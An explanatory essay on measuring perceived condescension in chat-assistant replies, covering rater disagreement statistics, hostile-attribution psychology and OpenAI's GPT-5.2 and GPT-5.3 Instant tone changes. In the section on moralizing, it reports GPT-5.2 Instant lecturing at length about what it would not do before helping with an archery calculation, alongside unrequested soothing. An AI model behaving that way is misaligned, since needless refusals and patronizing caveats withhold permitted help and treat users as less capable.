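# Measuring perceived condescension in model outputs when raters disagree

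## What is being measured, and why raters differ

Perceived condescension is a person's impression that a text treats them, or someone else, as less capable or lower in standing than they are. Developers of chat assistants can assess this aspect of tone by having people, or other language models, rate a model's replies. People who judge texts for such a study are called raters, or "annotators" in many papers, and they often disagree about whether a reply is kind or demeaning. An evaluation can combine their ratings into one verdict per reply, keep the full distribution of ratings, or try to predict how each person will react. Which approach makes sense depends on what the ratings measure and why they differ.

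When OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant on March 3, 2026, it gave the tone of the older GPT-5.2 Instant as one of the reasons. In its announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI conceded that the older model could come across as overbearing and make unwarranted assumptions about what users felt or wanted. The announcement included both models' answers to the question "why can't i find love in san francisco". GPT-5.2 Instant began with "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you", which OpenAI called unnecessary and unhelpful. It then went through the city's gender ratio, working hours and dating apps, added that none of this made the user unlovable, and offered to "diagnose this properly". GPT-5.3 Instant began by saying that a lot of people struggle with dating in San Francisco.

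OpenAI reported numbers for factual accuracy but only example replies for tone. On questions in fields such as medicine, law and finance, GPT-5.3 Instant produced 26.8% fewer hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) than earlier models when it could search the web, and 19.7% fewer when it could not. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, the reductions were 22.5% and 9.6%. OpenAI could have built a similar test for tone by collecting conversations that annoyed people, putting the same questions to GPT-5.3 Instant and an earlier model, and having people rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

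OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists personality and style among the things the company assesses, so OpenAI does evaluate tone in some form. The Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave, and OpenAI put overall compliance with it at 82% for GPT-5 Instant and 84% for GPT-5.3 Instant. Those percentages combine results for rules about honesty, safety and much else, with only a few test cases per rule, so the two-point gain is almost no evidence that the newer model talks down to people less.

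The two San Francisco answers are also more alike than the announcement suggests. GPT-5.3 Instant's answer still offers reassurance. It says early on that the trouble is not usually that there is "something wrong with" people who struggle, and repeats the point near the end with "Not a personal failure." The reassurance has mostly just moved to a different place and now refers to "people" instead of "you". That may be enough to change how readers react to the answer. But a reader who objects to unrequested comfort may object to both answers, and nobody can settle this by comparing the two texts.

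### What the complaints can show

Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* describes Reddit posts by users who felt "infantilized" when ChatGPT treated their plain requests for information as signs of panic. Some canceled their subscriptions. Entrepreneur itself called the language condescending. Complaints like these show that some people felt condescended to, and they often quote the words that caused the feeling, so they are a good source of phrases to test.

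Online complaints cannot show what share of readers disliked a model's tone. Suppose that a million people receive a reassuring opening and 500 of them complain online. That could mean that 1% of readers disliked the opening and one in twenty of those posted about it, or that half disliked it and one in a thousand of those posted. People who liked the tone or never noticed it had no reason to post. Caddy (2026) reports in *I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits* that some users love the validating manner that Caddy dislikes.

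Complaints about tone also mix several grievances. TechRadar's *ChatGPT 5.2 branded a ‘step backwards’ by disappointed early users* reported that Reddit users were calling GPT-5.2 "boring" and "too corporate" within a day of its release, and neither term means condescending. Eastwood (2026), in *I’ve told AI countless times to quit that servile tone*, objects to reassurance and flattery as servile. A servile speaker acts inferior to the listener, while a condescending one acts superior, so two people can dislike the same sentence for opposite reasons, and a count of thumbs-down clicks would not distinguish between them.

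Publicity also complicates the ratings. Hall, in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less ‘cringe’*, noted that the formulaic replies had become a source of memes, and some readers will probably wince on sight at a phrase that has become a running joke. Complaints continued after the March release. A user of a later model, in a post on OpenAI's forum titled *5.5 Instant made me leave ChatGPT*, found its stock phrases of understanding "patronizing". Neither a single complaint like this nor an absence of complaints would show whether the March change worked.

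Some evidence comes from people who did not select themselves by complaining. *Empathy on Demand* (2026) tested support after verbal harassment. Participants felt more heard after replies from language models (mean rating 5.43) than after replies from human experts (4.15) or non-experts (4.39), and they also felt better able to cope. A soothing reply from a machine can therefore be welcome, but a person could feel both heard and talked down to. Almost anyone would also expect comfort after harassment, whereas people may not expect it when they ask about dating in a particular city.

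### Intent, wording and impression

A rating of condescension might capture the speaker's intent, the features of the text, or the impression it makes on a reader. Studies do not always separate these. *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* (Price, Gifford-Moore and colleagues, 2020) used a questionnaire that mixed all three. In it, 588 paid raters judged about 44,000 reader comments from a Canadian newspaper's website. One item asked whether a comment was intended to insult, antagonize, provoke or troll. Another asked whether a member of the group under discussion would feel that a generalization was unfair, which required raters to guess someone else's impression. The condescension item was about the text, and described a condescending comment as one that assumes an attitude of superiority and implies that the other person is ignorant, child-like, naive or unintelligent. A "yes" to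 that item records a bystander's judgment of the wording, not how the person the comment addressed or described took it.

Intent is a doubtful standard for judging whether a model is condescending. When a friend says "you're not broken", the listener can ask what the friend really thinks of them. When the same words come from GPT-5.2 Instant, there are at least two possible speakers, OpenAI and the model. OpenAI wanted such phrases to calm people down, according to Entrepreneur. As for the model, there is no agreed test for whether it holds anyone in low regard. A researcher might look inside it for an estimate of the user's competence, but finding a low one would not settle much, since a good teacher also has a low estimate of what a beginner knows and can explain things without talking down. Kind intentions are a weak defense even between people, because much of what we call patronizing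 is sincerely meant to help, and the sincerity is sometimes what grates.

Wording is much easier to assess, because a rater or a program can check a reply for unrequested reassurance, needless simplification, or an unneeded correction. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) takes this approach to a related subject, emotional support. Two model judges (language models prompted to rate texts in place of people) scored 8,930 replies by GPT-5.6 to Reddit posts in which people vented or sought advice. They scored three behaviors separately: soothing the user, reframing how the user sees the situation, and endorsing the user's own view of it. Soothing accompanied quite different advice. When asked to reply as a friend or as a therapist, GPT-5.6 soothed more in both roles than it did by default, while reframing and endorsement moved in opposite directions.

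By those categories, "you're not broken" is clearly soothing. But it would get the same score whether the reader felt comforted or insulted, because the categories measure only the text. Only readers can report whether a text seems condescending to them, and researchers have to establish separately which features give that impression, to whom, and how often. In the San Francisco case, OpenAI did not publish the reaction of the person who typed the question, who was best placed to judge.

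### Rudeness, toxicity and moralizing

Condescension is harder to measure than related qualities such as rudeness, and tools built for those qualities may miss it. Rudeness breaks the ordinary rules of politeness, whereas "You're not broken" is polite and warm, and the listener objects to what it assumes about them. On one account, condescension is a clash between the standing a speaker gives the listener and the standing the listener claims, and a speaker can be courteous while giving someone a low standing.

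In content moderation, toxicity usually means abusive or insulting language that drives people out of a conversation. Price and colleagues compared their raters' labels with scores from Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector, and found that condescension was largely independent of overt toxicity. In their sample of newspaper comments, 5.5% counted as condescending and 2.5% as openly hostile. People wrote these comments to and about each other, often in anger. Assistants rarely write that way, so condescension probably overlaps with toxicity even less in model replies, but this is a guess that the newspaper data cannot confirm.

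Standard safety tests do not measure condescension. The results that OpenAI published for GPT-5.2 cover harassment, hate, mental health and emotional reliance, among other categories, but not condescension. The Instant model's mental health score rose from 0.883 in version 5.1 to 0.995 in version 5.2. These two scores are not enough to show that the work behind the gain also produced the soothing phrases, and OpenAI does not claim that it did.

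Moralizing is the hardest related concept to separate from condescension, because the same reply can draw either complaint. A moralizing reply tells users what they ought to do, or treats a request as suspect. OpenAI's announcement also includes an example of this. Asked for help with trajectory calculations for very long-distance archery, GPT-5.2 Instant first explained at length what it would not do, on the ground that such work could make a weapon more effective. One archer might feel accused without feeling stupid. Another might feel that the model was deciding what an adult may know, which is a judgment of standing and falls under perceived condescension as defined above.

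Some evaluations settle by definition what counts as patronizing. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) has a model judge choose exactly one tone label for each reply. The patronizing label covers help that assumes low competence, simplifies too much and talks down. It does not cover telling users what they should or should not do, or a sarcastic or belittling tone. The supportive label covers replies that acknowledge a user's difficulty and encourage them. These definitions are sensible, but a judge limited to one label cannot mark a reply as both supportive and patronizing, and GPT-5.2 Instant's opening looks like both.

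### Why raters disagree

Some disagreement comes from ambiguity in the text itself. For example, telling a user "you're not broken" raises the possibility that they are. One rater may take the sentence as a stock phrase of comfort and barely notice it, while another may take it as a sign that the model mistook an ordinary question for a cry for help. The words support both readings, so more careful rating would not remove the ambiguity.

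Missing context is another source of disagreement. The October 27, 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who is having a hard time a year after their father's death. The recommended reply tells the user that it is completely natural to still be thinking about him. This is much the same kind of comfort as "you're not broken", but few people would call it condescending there, because the user has described the pain first. Whether the San Francisco question calls for comfort also depends on what came before it. OpenAI printed only the question, but GPT-5.3 Instant's answer refers to how the user talks about relationships and to an upcoming move to New York, neither of which the question mentions. The user might find the answer attentive if those details came from earlier conversations, but it is presumptuous if the model made them up. A rater who sees only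 the question and answer cannot tell which happened, and two raters may make different assumptions. OpenAI concedes that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation, and an outside rater usually knows even less. Price and colleagues' raters also lacked context, since they saw each comment without the article or the thread around it.

Raters may also be applying different definitions. OpenAI's Model Spec has a guideline against condescending or patronizing replies. In its example of a bad reply, a user calls Massachusetts a favorite state and the model pedantically points out that it is a commonwealth. The guideline also warns against over-explaining and "diagnosing". Other sections cover preachy refusals and "therapy speak", and one notes that users may find needless disclaimers condescending. GPT-5.2 Instant's answer probably fails OpenAI's guideline, if only because it offers to diagnose.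 It probably passes under the newspaper questionnaire, because "you're not broken" does not imply that anyone is ignorant or naive. Under the tone-judge prompt, the result depends on whether unrequested comfort counts as assuming low competence.

In small trials, Price and colleagues found that more precise and comprehensive definitions did not make raters more likely to agree or improve the data. Relying mostly on the raters' own understanding of each word, with a short explanation added, worked best. People seem to have their own sense of "condescending" that a paragraph of instructions does not change, at least when they rate short newspaper comments. A narrower question about model replies, such as whether a reply comforts someone who did not ask for comfort, may be easier to define, but asking it would mean going back to measuring wording rather than perceived condescension.

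The remaining differences concern how people use a scale. Suppose three raters score two replies, the "you're not broken" opening and the correction about Massachusetts, from 1 (not at all condescending) to 7 (extremely condescending). Ana gives them 3 and 2, and Ben gives them 5 and 4. If we subtract two from each of Ben's ratings, he and Ana agree exactly. This difference is rater severity, a tendency to give higher condescension ratings than others to all texts alike. Carla gives the replies 2 and 6 because she finds the reassurance harmless and the pedantry insufferable. She and Ana order the replies differently, so correcting for severity by adding or subtracting a constant can't remove their disagreement. This difference in ordering is a rater-by-text interaction.

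Ratings also contain noise, the variation that appears when the same rater judges the same text twice. Ana might see the first reply again next week and give it a 4, even though the reply hasn't changed. With only one rating per reply, nobody can tell whether Carla really orders the two replies differently or was distracted for a moment. Separating the two takes repeated ratings and some statistics. The newspaper raters spent an average of 12 to 13 seconds on a comment. One comment that called its target ignorant and added a vulgar insult was rated not needlessly hostile. Price and colleagues consider this a plain error, but they admit that in less obvious cases it is hard to tell an error from a reasonable reading.

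These causes can be hard to tell apart. A rater with a broad definition of condescension will look severe, and one who thinks of it mainly as pedantry will show up as an interaction. Missing context can look like any of the other causes.

### One label per reply, and agreement beyond chance

Researchers usually handle disagreement by giving each text a single label, which they reach by majority vote, averaging, a referee or a statistical model. Price and colleagues used a weighted vote. They mixed in comments with known answers and used each rater's accuracy on these as a trustworthiness score. They removed anyone who fell below 78%, along with all of that person's earlier ratings. Each comment got three raters, and up to five if the first ones disagreed too much. In their worked example, four raters with scores of 0.78, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95 say yes and one with a score of 1.0 says no. The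 label is yes, and its confidence is the yes raters' share of the total score, 3.48 / 4.48, or 0.78.

That procedure suits a question with a right answer that some raters miss. For impressions, it is less clear what the confidence of 0.78 means. It is closest to the share of readers who would find the comment condescending, and could be the probability that the comment is condescending only if that is a fact independent of how people take it. Even as an estimate of that share, it relies on a very small sample of three to five raters, and the weights favor raters who agreed with the researchers on the test comments. The researchers did try to restrict those tests to clear cases, though, and they published the individual ratings so that others could combine them differently. Averages are also ambiguous. A mean of 4 on the seven-point scale can come from a reply that everyone finds slightly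 off or from one that half the raters find fine and the other half intolerable, and a developer would want to treat those two replies differently.

The single label also shapes what counts as a good automatic detector. Price and colleagues trained a classifier on their labels, using an early language model called BERT, and compared it with individual raters on how well each matched the pooled verdict of other raters. They measured this by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a comment labeled condescending gets a higher score than one that is not. BERT reached 0.78 and a single rater 0.72. Part of this gap may come from the format, since a classifier gives graded scores and a rater can only say yes or no. Either way, the comparison rewards agreement with the majority, so someone who reliably hears condescension where most people do not will score poorly, however accurately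 they report their own impression.

Researchers usually check how far raters agree before trusting their labels, but the raw percentage is misleading when the trait is rare. Suppose two raters each judge 100 replies. Both flag the same 2 as condescending, each flags 4 more that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 90. They agree on 92 of the 100. But each flagged only 6 replies, and two people who flag 6% of replies at random will agree most of the time because both pass nearly everything. The chance that both flag a given reply is 0.06 × 0.06, or 0.0036, and the chance that both pass it is 0.94 × 0.94, or 0.8836. These add up to 0.887, so random flagging alone would produce nearly 89% agreement.

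Kappa, a common measure of chance-corrected agreement, is the agreement that raters achieve beyond chance as a share of the most they could achieve beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.29

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low figure here reflects real disagreement, since the raters agreed on 2 of the 10 replies that at least one of them flagged.

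| Two raters, 100 replies | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Both pass | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condescension is rare | 2 | 4 | 4 | 90 | 92% | 0.29 |
| Condescension is common | 46 | 4 | 4 | 46 | 92% | 0.84 |
| B never flags anything | 0 | 6 | 0 | 94 | 94% | 0.00 |
| A is harsher than B | 2 | 8 | 0 | 90 | 92% | 0.31 |

With the same eight disagreements, kappa rises to 0.84 if about half the replies are condescending. Kappa from a sample rich in condescending replies is therefore a poor guide to how raters would agree on ordinary traffic, where such replies may be scarce. Kappa is still worth using because a rater who passes everything without reading it, as in the third row, gets higher raw agreement than the careful rater in the first row. But kappa is also unstable when so few replies are flagged. If the raters in the first row had agreed on two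 more replies, flagging one and passing the other, kappa would have been 0.47 instead of 0.29.

Kappa in this form needs two raters who judge the same texts. Krippendorff's alpha works on the same principle, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, but allows for many raters who each see only some of the texts. Price and colleagues report an alpha of 0.36 for condescension, 0.36 for hostility, and 0.26 for the broader question of whether a comment belongs in a healthy conversation, so condescension was not unusually contentious in that dataset. Alpha rose as they required higher trustworthiness scores from raters. They take this as a sign that the scores identify reliable raters, which is plausible, though a stricter filter might also select raters who read comments the way the researchers do.

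Neither statistic shows what kind of disagreement the raters have. In the last row of the table, A flags every reply that B flags and others as well, so the whole pattern could be a difference in severity, with A having the lower threshold. In the first row, each rater flags replies that the other accepts, which could be noise or could mean that the two are put off by different things. Kappa is nearly the same in both cases, and alpha, which pools both raters' flags before calculating chance agreement, is 0.29 in both.

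## Hostile attribution: how people read ambiguous slights

For more than forty years, psychologists have studied why some people take offense at acts that others shrug off. Much of this work concerns hostile attribution bias, a tendency to read hostile intent into acts whose intent is unclear, such as a bump in a corridor or a laugh from across the room. Perceiving condescension is different because someone who finds "you're not broken" demeaning may still think the speaker meant it kindly. Most of the studies also concern provocations between people, and many of the participants were children. Still, this research is the closest thing to a tested account of why people react so differently to the same ambiguous act, and it includes experiments in which the researchers controlled what the other person seemed to intend.

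### Dodge's puzzle experiment

The psychologist Kenneth Dodge ran the best-known of these experiments for his doctoral dissertation. He published it in *Social cognition and children's aggressive behavior* (1980) and retells it in *Children's Defensive Mindset* (2024). Half of the participants were schoolboys whose teachers and classmates described them as chronically aggressive, and the other half were schoolboys who were not. Each boy came to the laboratory alone and worked on a puzzle, competing for a prize against a boy he didn't know in the next room. During a break halfway through, he heard over an intercom what he believed was his rival walking in to look at his puzzle. It was one of three recordings, chosen at random.

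In the hostile version, the rival said "I don't want him to win that dumb prize" and announced that he would mess up the puzzle. Crashing sounds followed. In the benign version, he decided to help by adding some pieces, and after the crash he said "I didn't mean to drop it." In the ambiguous version, he said only that a lot of the puzzle was done, and the crash came after a pause. Every boy lost his puzzle and his chance at the prize, so only the evidence of the rival's intent differed between versions. The experimenter then left the boy alone with a half-finished puzzle that supposedly belonged to the rival, and secretly filmed what the boy did.

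| What the rival seemed to intend | Aggressive boys who retaliated | Non-aggressive boys who retaliated |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 47% | 40% |
| Help | 0% | 0% |
| Unclear | 20% | 7% |

The aggressive boys differed from the others mainly when the rival's intent was ambiguous. The two groups behaved much alike when the rival was plainly hostile, and none of the aggressive boys retaliated against a rival who had meant to help, so they were not simply more eager to wreck things. Dodge concludes that in the ambiguous condition the aggressive boys responded as if the rival had meant harm, while the others responded as if he had not. That slightly overstates the result, because four in five of the aggressive boys did not retaliate in that condition. The groups may also have been very small. All of these percentages would fit groups of 15, in which case three aggressive boys and one of the others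 retaliated in the ambiguous condition, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Dodge also had boys imagine incidents such as a classmate spilling milk on their lap. Aggressive boys judged the classmate's act deliberate 25% of the time, and non-aggressive boys 17% of the time. Boys in both groups were more likely to say they would retaliate if they saw hostile intent. Those who saw it said they would retaliate 60% of the time, compared with 26% for those who saw an accident.

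If raters of model replies behave like this, they could agree about plainly insulting or plainly respectful replies and still disagree about "you're not broken". Screening raters with clear-cut test items, as Price and colleagues tried to do with their newspaper comments, would not show how each rater tends to judge ambiguous replies.

### From noticing a slight to acting on it

In 1994, Nicki Crick and Dodge described what happens between the crash and the retaliation. Their model of social information processing has six steps:

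1. The child notices some of the available cues, such as a tone of voice.
2. The child interprets them, including what the other person intended.
3. The child settles on a goal, such as getting even or staying friends.
4. The child thinks of possible responses.
5. The child weighs these and picks one.
6. The child acts.

At each step the child draws on memories of earlier encounters, and the outcome becomes another memory. Hostile attribution belongs to the second step, but people can differ at any step. In his more recent account, Dodge gives emotion a larger role and places it right after interpretation. He also proposes that people act on the first response that meets a minimum standard of acceptability, which anger, tiredness or alcohol can lower.

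A rating of condescension records roughly what happens at the second step. A thumbs-down click, an angry post or a canceled subscription comes at the sixth, after the user has decided that reacting is worthwhile. Dodge reports that depressed children, like aggressive ones, often read hostile intent into ambiguous acts, but they withdraw because they expect retaliation to make things worse. An adult user with the same habits might feel talked down to and just close the window. Developers could learn about that person from a rating study but not from counting complaints.

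### How strong the link is

Many studies have found a link between hostile attribution and aggression. *Hostile Intent Attribution and Aggressive Behavior in Children Revisited* (Verhoef, Alsem and colleagues, 2019) pooled 111 studies with 29,272 participants and found an average Cohen's d of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.39). Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. At 0.33, a randomly chosen aggressive child would have a higher hostile attribution score than a randomly chosen non-aggressive child about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no link. The link is real but too weak to identify which individual children are aggressive.

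The link between hostile attribution and aggression varied in strength from study to study. Differences between studies accounted for 69% of the variance in the results, far more than sampling error did, and Verhoef and colleagues could explain only part of those differences. The link was stronger among children in clinical treatment for aggression (0.48) than among ordinary schoolchildren (0.27), and stronger among aggressive children whose peers rejected them (0.61) than in samples chosen for aggression alone (0.30).

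The way researchers presented the provocation seemed to matter most. Almost all of the effects came from hypothetical stories, and the average effects for the main story formats ranged from 0.23 for videos to 0.44 for stories that children read themselves. When a real peer provoked the child on the spot, the average was 1.33. Verhoef and colleagues take this as support for the idea that the bias appears mainly when people are emotionally involved. That would matter for evaluations of chatbots, because a paid rater who reads a stranger's conversation is in much the same position as a child listening to a story, while the user is more like the child who was provoked. A panel of outside raters might then underestimate how much users differ. But the figure of 1.33 rests on three effects from two studies with 57 children in total, so it justifies little more than running the comparison with chatbots.

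Spilled milk and broken puzzles are also very different from a sentence on a screen. *It's not just what you say, it's how you say it too* comes closer because it had adolescents judge spoken comments. The more aggressive ones read more hostility into comments with ambiguous wording and a neutral tone of voice, but not into comments where the wording was positive and the tone was not. The researchers suggest that missing information, which people fill in from their own expectations, may bring out the bias more than conflicting information does. A chatbot's text has no audible tone, so readers have a lot to fill in. But the wording of "you're not broken" is positive. If readers object to it because the warm words clash with a belittling assumption, it may be closer to the comments that aggressive and non-aggressive adolescents read alike.

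The bias persists into adulthood. Klein Tuente, Bogaerts and Veling reviewed 25 studies of adults in *Hostile attribution bias and aggression in adults*, which Dodge cites as confirming the link between the bias and aggression. Quan, Wang and colleagues (2022) later surveyed 600 Chinese undergraduates for *Hostile Attribution Bias and Anger Rumination Sequentially Mediate the Association Between Trait*. They found that hostile attribution correlated at 0.34 with being quick to anger and at 0.37 with reactive aggression, which is aggression in response to a perceived provocation. A correlation of 0.37 means the two scores share about 14% of their variance. The students described themselves on every measure in a single session, so people who readily admit to bad thoughts and bad behavior would push the correlations up.

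### Measuring the trait, and how long a score lasts

Researchers usually measure hostile attribution in adults with short stories. The Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire uses 15, in which another person's unpleasant act is intentional, accidental or ambiguous. People write down why they think the person did it and how they would respond, and rate how much they blame the person. Trained coders then score the written answers from 1 to 5 for hostility and aggression. *Relationship of neurocognitive ability, perspective taking, and psychoticism with hostile attribution bias* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2022) analyzed answers to the five ambiguous stories from 184 young adults in South Korea. People who saw more hostility also assigned more blame (a correlation of 0.60), but they were hardly any more likely to describe an aggressive response (0.07). This fits the idea that interpreting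 a slight and reacting to it are separate steps.

Koo and colleagues also tested whether people who saw more hostility were worse at reading other people in general. Participants looked at photographs of eyes and picked the word that best described what the person was thinking or feeling. Those who did worse tended to see more hostility in the ambiguous stories, but the correlation was only -0.22, so difficulty reading others explains at most a small part of why some people see more hostility.

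The Social Information Processing–Attribution Bias Questionnaire (SIP-ABQ) can be scored without coders. It has eight scenarios, including one in which someone you often see at a coffee shop cuts in line in front of you. After each scenario, people rate two hostile explanations from 0 (not at all likely) to 3 (very likely), for 16 items in total. In one item, a friend who gave away a secret "wanted me to feel stupid" for asking them to keep it. This is close to condescension, but it adds malice. The questionnaire has no item for the belief that others look down on you without meaning any harm.

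Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Hostile Attribution Bias Mediates the Relationship Between Structural Variations in the Left*, report two reliability figures for a Chinese version of the SIP-ABQ. Cronbach's alpha, which reflects how consistently people answer the items, was 0.92 among 82 students. The retest correlation over six months was 0.61 in a separate, much larger sample. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Hostile attribution bias and angry rumination*, report the same retest correlation for 941 students, with alphas of 0.88 on the first test and 0.91 on the second.

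A company that wanted to store a sensitivity score for each rater or user should give more weight to the 0.61 than to the 0.92. If scores follow a bell curve, only about 40% of the people in the top tenth would still be there half a year later. Inconsistent answers explain part of the movement, but correcting for them with the two alphas raises the correlation only from 0.61 to about 0.68. Some of the remaining change may come from mood on the day of the test, which alpha cannot detect, and some may be real change in the trait. *Rumination Mediates the Relation of Hostile Attribution to Psychological Maladjustment Among Adolescents* reports that in a four-week diary study, *Capturing mechanisms of change*, children's aggression rose in weeks when their hostile attribution rose. A score like this is good enough to compare groups of raters, or to test whether the trait predicts ratings in a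 study done the same week, but it is a poor basis for a permanent label on one person. These figures are for hostility, and a score for sensitivity to condescension could be more or less stable.

### Sensitivity to injustice and rejection

Psychologists also measure kinds of touchiness other than hostile attribution. People high in justice sensitivity readily notice unfairness and react strongly to it. Researchers score this separately for unfairness that people suffer (victim sensitivity), see others suffer (observer sensitivity) and cause (perpetrator sensitivity). People high in rejection sensitivity expect rejection, notice it readily and overreact to it. Either trait could plausibly make someone see condescension in a reassuring reply, because the reply may seem to treat them unfairly or to exclude them from a group of competent people.

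Hostile attribution overlaps surprisingly little with sensitivity to victimization, provocation, and rejection. Bondü and Richter (2016), in *Interrelations of Justice, Rejection, Provocation, and Moral Disgust Sensitivity and Their Links*, surveyed 349 German adults, mostly students and mostly women. Hostile attribution correlated at 0.17 with victim sensitivity, at 0.24 with provocation sensitivity (a tendency to find other people's behavior provoking), and at 0.09 with rejection sensitivity. The last correlation is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. The scales for hostile attribution and rejection were fairly unreliable (alphas of 0.70 and 0.68), which would shrink the correlations, but correcting for this would raise the one for rejection only to about 0.13.

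One questionnaire therefore won't capture everything that makes a rater sensitive. Even if hostile attribution did not predict condescension ratings, other personality traits might. The difference between victim and observer sensitivity also matters, because many raters judge replies written to somebody else. Bondü and Richter found that the two correlated at only 0.36, and that observer sensitivity had almost no relation to hostile attribution (0.03). Someone who is easily offended by slights to themselves may be fairly relaxed about slights to strangers, and vice versa.

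### A lower threshold or sharper perception

Someone who reports more slights than other people might need less evidence before calling a remark a slight, or might be better at telling slights from harmless remarks. In one experiment, children watched six videos: two of hostile acts, two of well-meant acts and two of accidents. Aggressive children were more accurate than others at recognizing the hostile acts and less accurate at recognizing the well-meant ones. A readiness to call acts hostile could produce this result, since a child who called every act hostile would get both hostile videos right and the other four wrong. Dodge describes aggressive children as better than most at detecting hostile intentions, which is close to the second explanation.

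Signal detection theory separates the two explanations. It assumes that every remark gives a person some impression of hostility, that real slights give a stronger impression on average than harmless remarks do, and that the person calls a remark a slight when the impression passes a threshold. Researchers then need two numbers for each rater: the share of real slights that the rater flags (hits) and the share of harmless remarks that the rater flags (false alarms). The function z turns each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Then

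d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

d' measures how well the rater tells slights from harmless remarks, and c measures how much evidence the rater requires before calling a remark a slight. A negative c means the rater requires little evidence.

| Rater | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 16% | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| B | 98% | 50% | 2.05 | −1.03 |
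| C | 93% | 7% | 2.95 | 0.00 |

B catches nearly every slight but also takes offense at half of the harmless remarks. A and B have nearly the same d', meaning they are about equally good at telling slights from harmless remarks, but B is more willing to call a remark a slight. C is better than either at telling them apart, with more hits and fewer false alarms than A.

Simple accuracy would mislead researchers here. On a test with equal numbers of slights and harmless remarks, A is right 84% of the time and B 74%, although they tell the two apart about equally well. Price and colleagues' 78% cutoff would keep A and remove B. The raw percentages also differ unevenly, by 14 points for slights and 34 for harmless remarks, even though a single shift in the threshold produces both differences. The boys Dodge studied may have differed in the same way, with a threshold shift that shows up mostly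 where the evidence is unclear.

A low threshold can be reasonable. If slights and harmless remarks were equally common, B's threshold would be best for someone who found missing a slight about eight times as bad as taking offense at a harmless remark. It would also make sense for someone who meets slights far more often than harmless remarks. Dodge traces hostile attribution partly to such experience, since children who suffered abuse, harsh parenting or rejection were more likely to develop it. Rates also vary by place. In a study of 1,299 eight-year-olds from 12 cultural groups, children saw hostile intent in an ambiguous provocation 17% of the time in Jinan, China, and 54% of the time in Zarqa, Jordan. If adults differ even half as much, recruiting raters from a different place could change an evaluation's average.

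Researchers can calculate d' for condescension only if they know which remarks are real slights. In a vignette, the writer decides this, so Dodge could script an accident and count the children who called it hostile. When a model says "you're not broken", there is no script and the model has no settled intent to settle the question, so researchers can't tell which judgments are hits. If they treated the majority's verdict as the right answer, d' would only measure agreement with the majority. They could instead take a set of plain replies, add an unrequested reassurance to half of them, and see how often each rater calls the two kinds condescending. They could calculate d' this way because they know which replies contain the reassurance, but it would show how strongly the rater responds to reassurance, not whether the rater is right to. They can, however, measure rater severity without any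 right answer.

### The dispute over microaggressions

Researchers who study microaggressions have argued about the same problem. Microaggressions are brief, everyday slights against members of a marginalized group, which the speaker may not intend. A standard example is telling an American-born person of Asian descent that they speak good English. The speaker means it as a compliment, but the listener may hear surprise that they are competent or that they belong, so it would often count as perceived condescension. Studies mostly ask people how often they have experienced microaggressions and how they are feeling, and those who report more tend to report worse mental health.

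In *Microaggressions: Strong Claims, Inadequate Evidence* (2017), the psychologist Scott Lilienfeld argued that a personality trait, negative emotionality, might explain part of the correlation between reported slights and distress. People high in this trait are prone to anxiety, irritability and feeling mistreated. They may notice or remember more slights than other people would in the same week, and they report more distress whatever happens to them. Reports of slights and distress would then be correlated even if the slights did no harm. Lilienfeld asked researchers to measure the trait and adjust for it, and to stop relying on the recipient's report alone.

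*Microaggressions: Clarification, Evidence, and Impact* (2020), a reply by the psychologist Monnica Williams, cites a study of African Americans in which microaggressions were still linked to symptoms of anxiety, stress and trauma after the researchers adjusted for negative emotionality. It also cites evidence that White students who said they were more likely to make such remarks scored higher on measures of prejudice. If so, recipients who find those remarks demeaning are often noticing real prejudice.

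Williams has the stronger argument about mental health, at least for the samples tested so far. Adjusting for negative emotionality may be too strict, because years of slights could make a person more anxious, and the adjustment would then remove part of the harm the study was trying to find. But the link between slights and distress can survive the adjustment even if negative emotionality also leads people to report more slights. Lilienfeld's point about the reports themselves therefore still stands as a hypothesis, and it is the part that matters for rating condescension.

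Ratings of model replies are a better way to test hostile attribution than surveys of people's lives. If one person reports ten slights a month and another reports two, they may differ in temperament or in how other people treat them. Raters who read the same reply are at least judging the same words, though past treatment can still affect how they interpret those words. A person who hears every month that their English is good has learned what the compliment often implies, and might rate it as more condescending than someone who has never heard it. A study would need to measure both temperament and past experience to separate their effects, and a high rating alone is not evidence that the rater is oversensitive.

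### Whether any of this applies to machines

People can suspect a machine of hostility or contempt only if they treat it as having attitudes. In *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, Edwards and Edwards (2022) tested whether they do. Correspondence bias is the tendency to infer that people's actions reflect their character or beliefs, even when circumstances explain the actions. In the experiment, 231 American adults watched a one-minute speech for or against legal medical marijuana, given by either a graduate assistant or Pepper, a humanoid robot with matching gestures. Edwards and Edwards told some participants that the speaker had chosen the position and others that the speaker was assigned it. Participants then rated what the speaker truly believed, from 1 (opposes legalization) to 7 (supports it).

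| Speaker | Speech for legalization | Speech against legalization | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.52 | 3.89 | 1.63 |
| Robot | 5.78 | 2.56 | 3.22 |

Participants largely assumed that both the human and the robot believed what they said, and it made no significant difference whether the speaker's position was chosen or assigned. They assumed this more strongly about the robot. Nearly all of that difference came from the speech against legalization, the unpopular position, which all participants in the analysis disagreed with. Participants were also more confident in their judgments of the robot than of the human.

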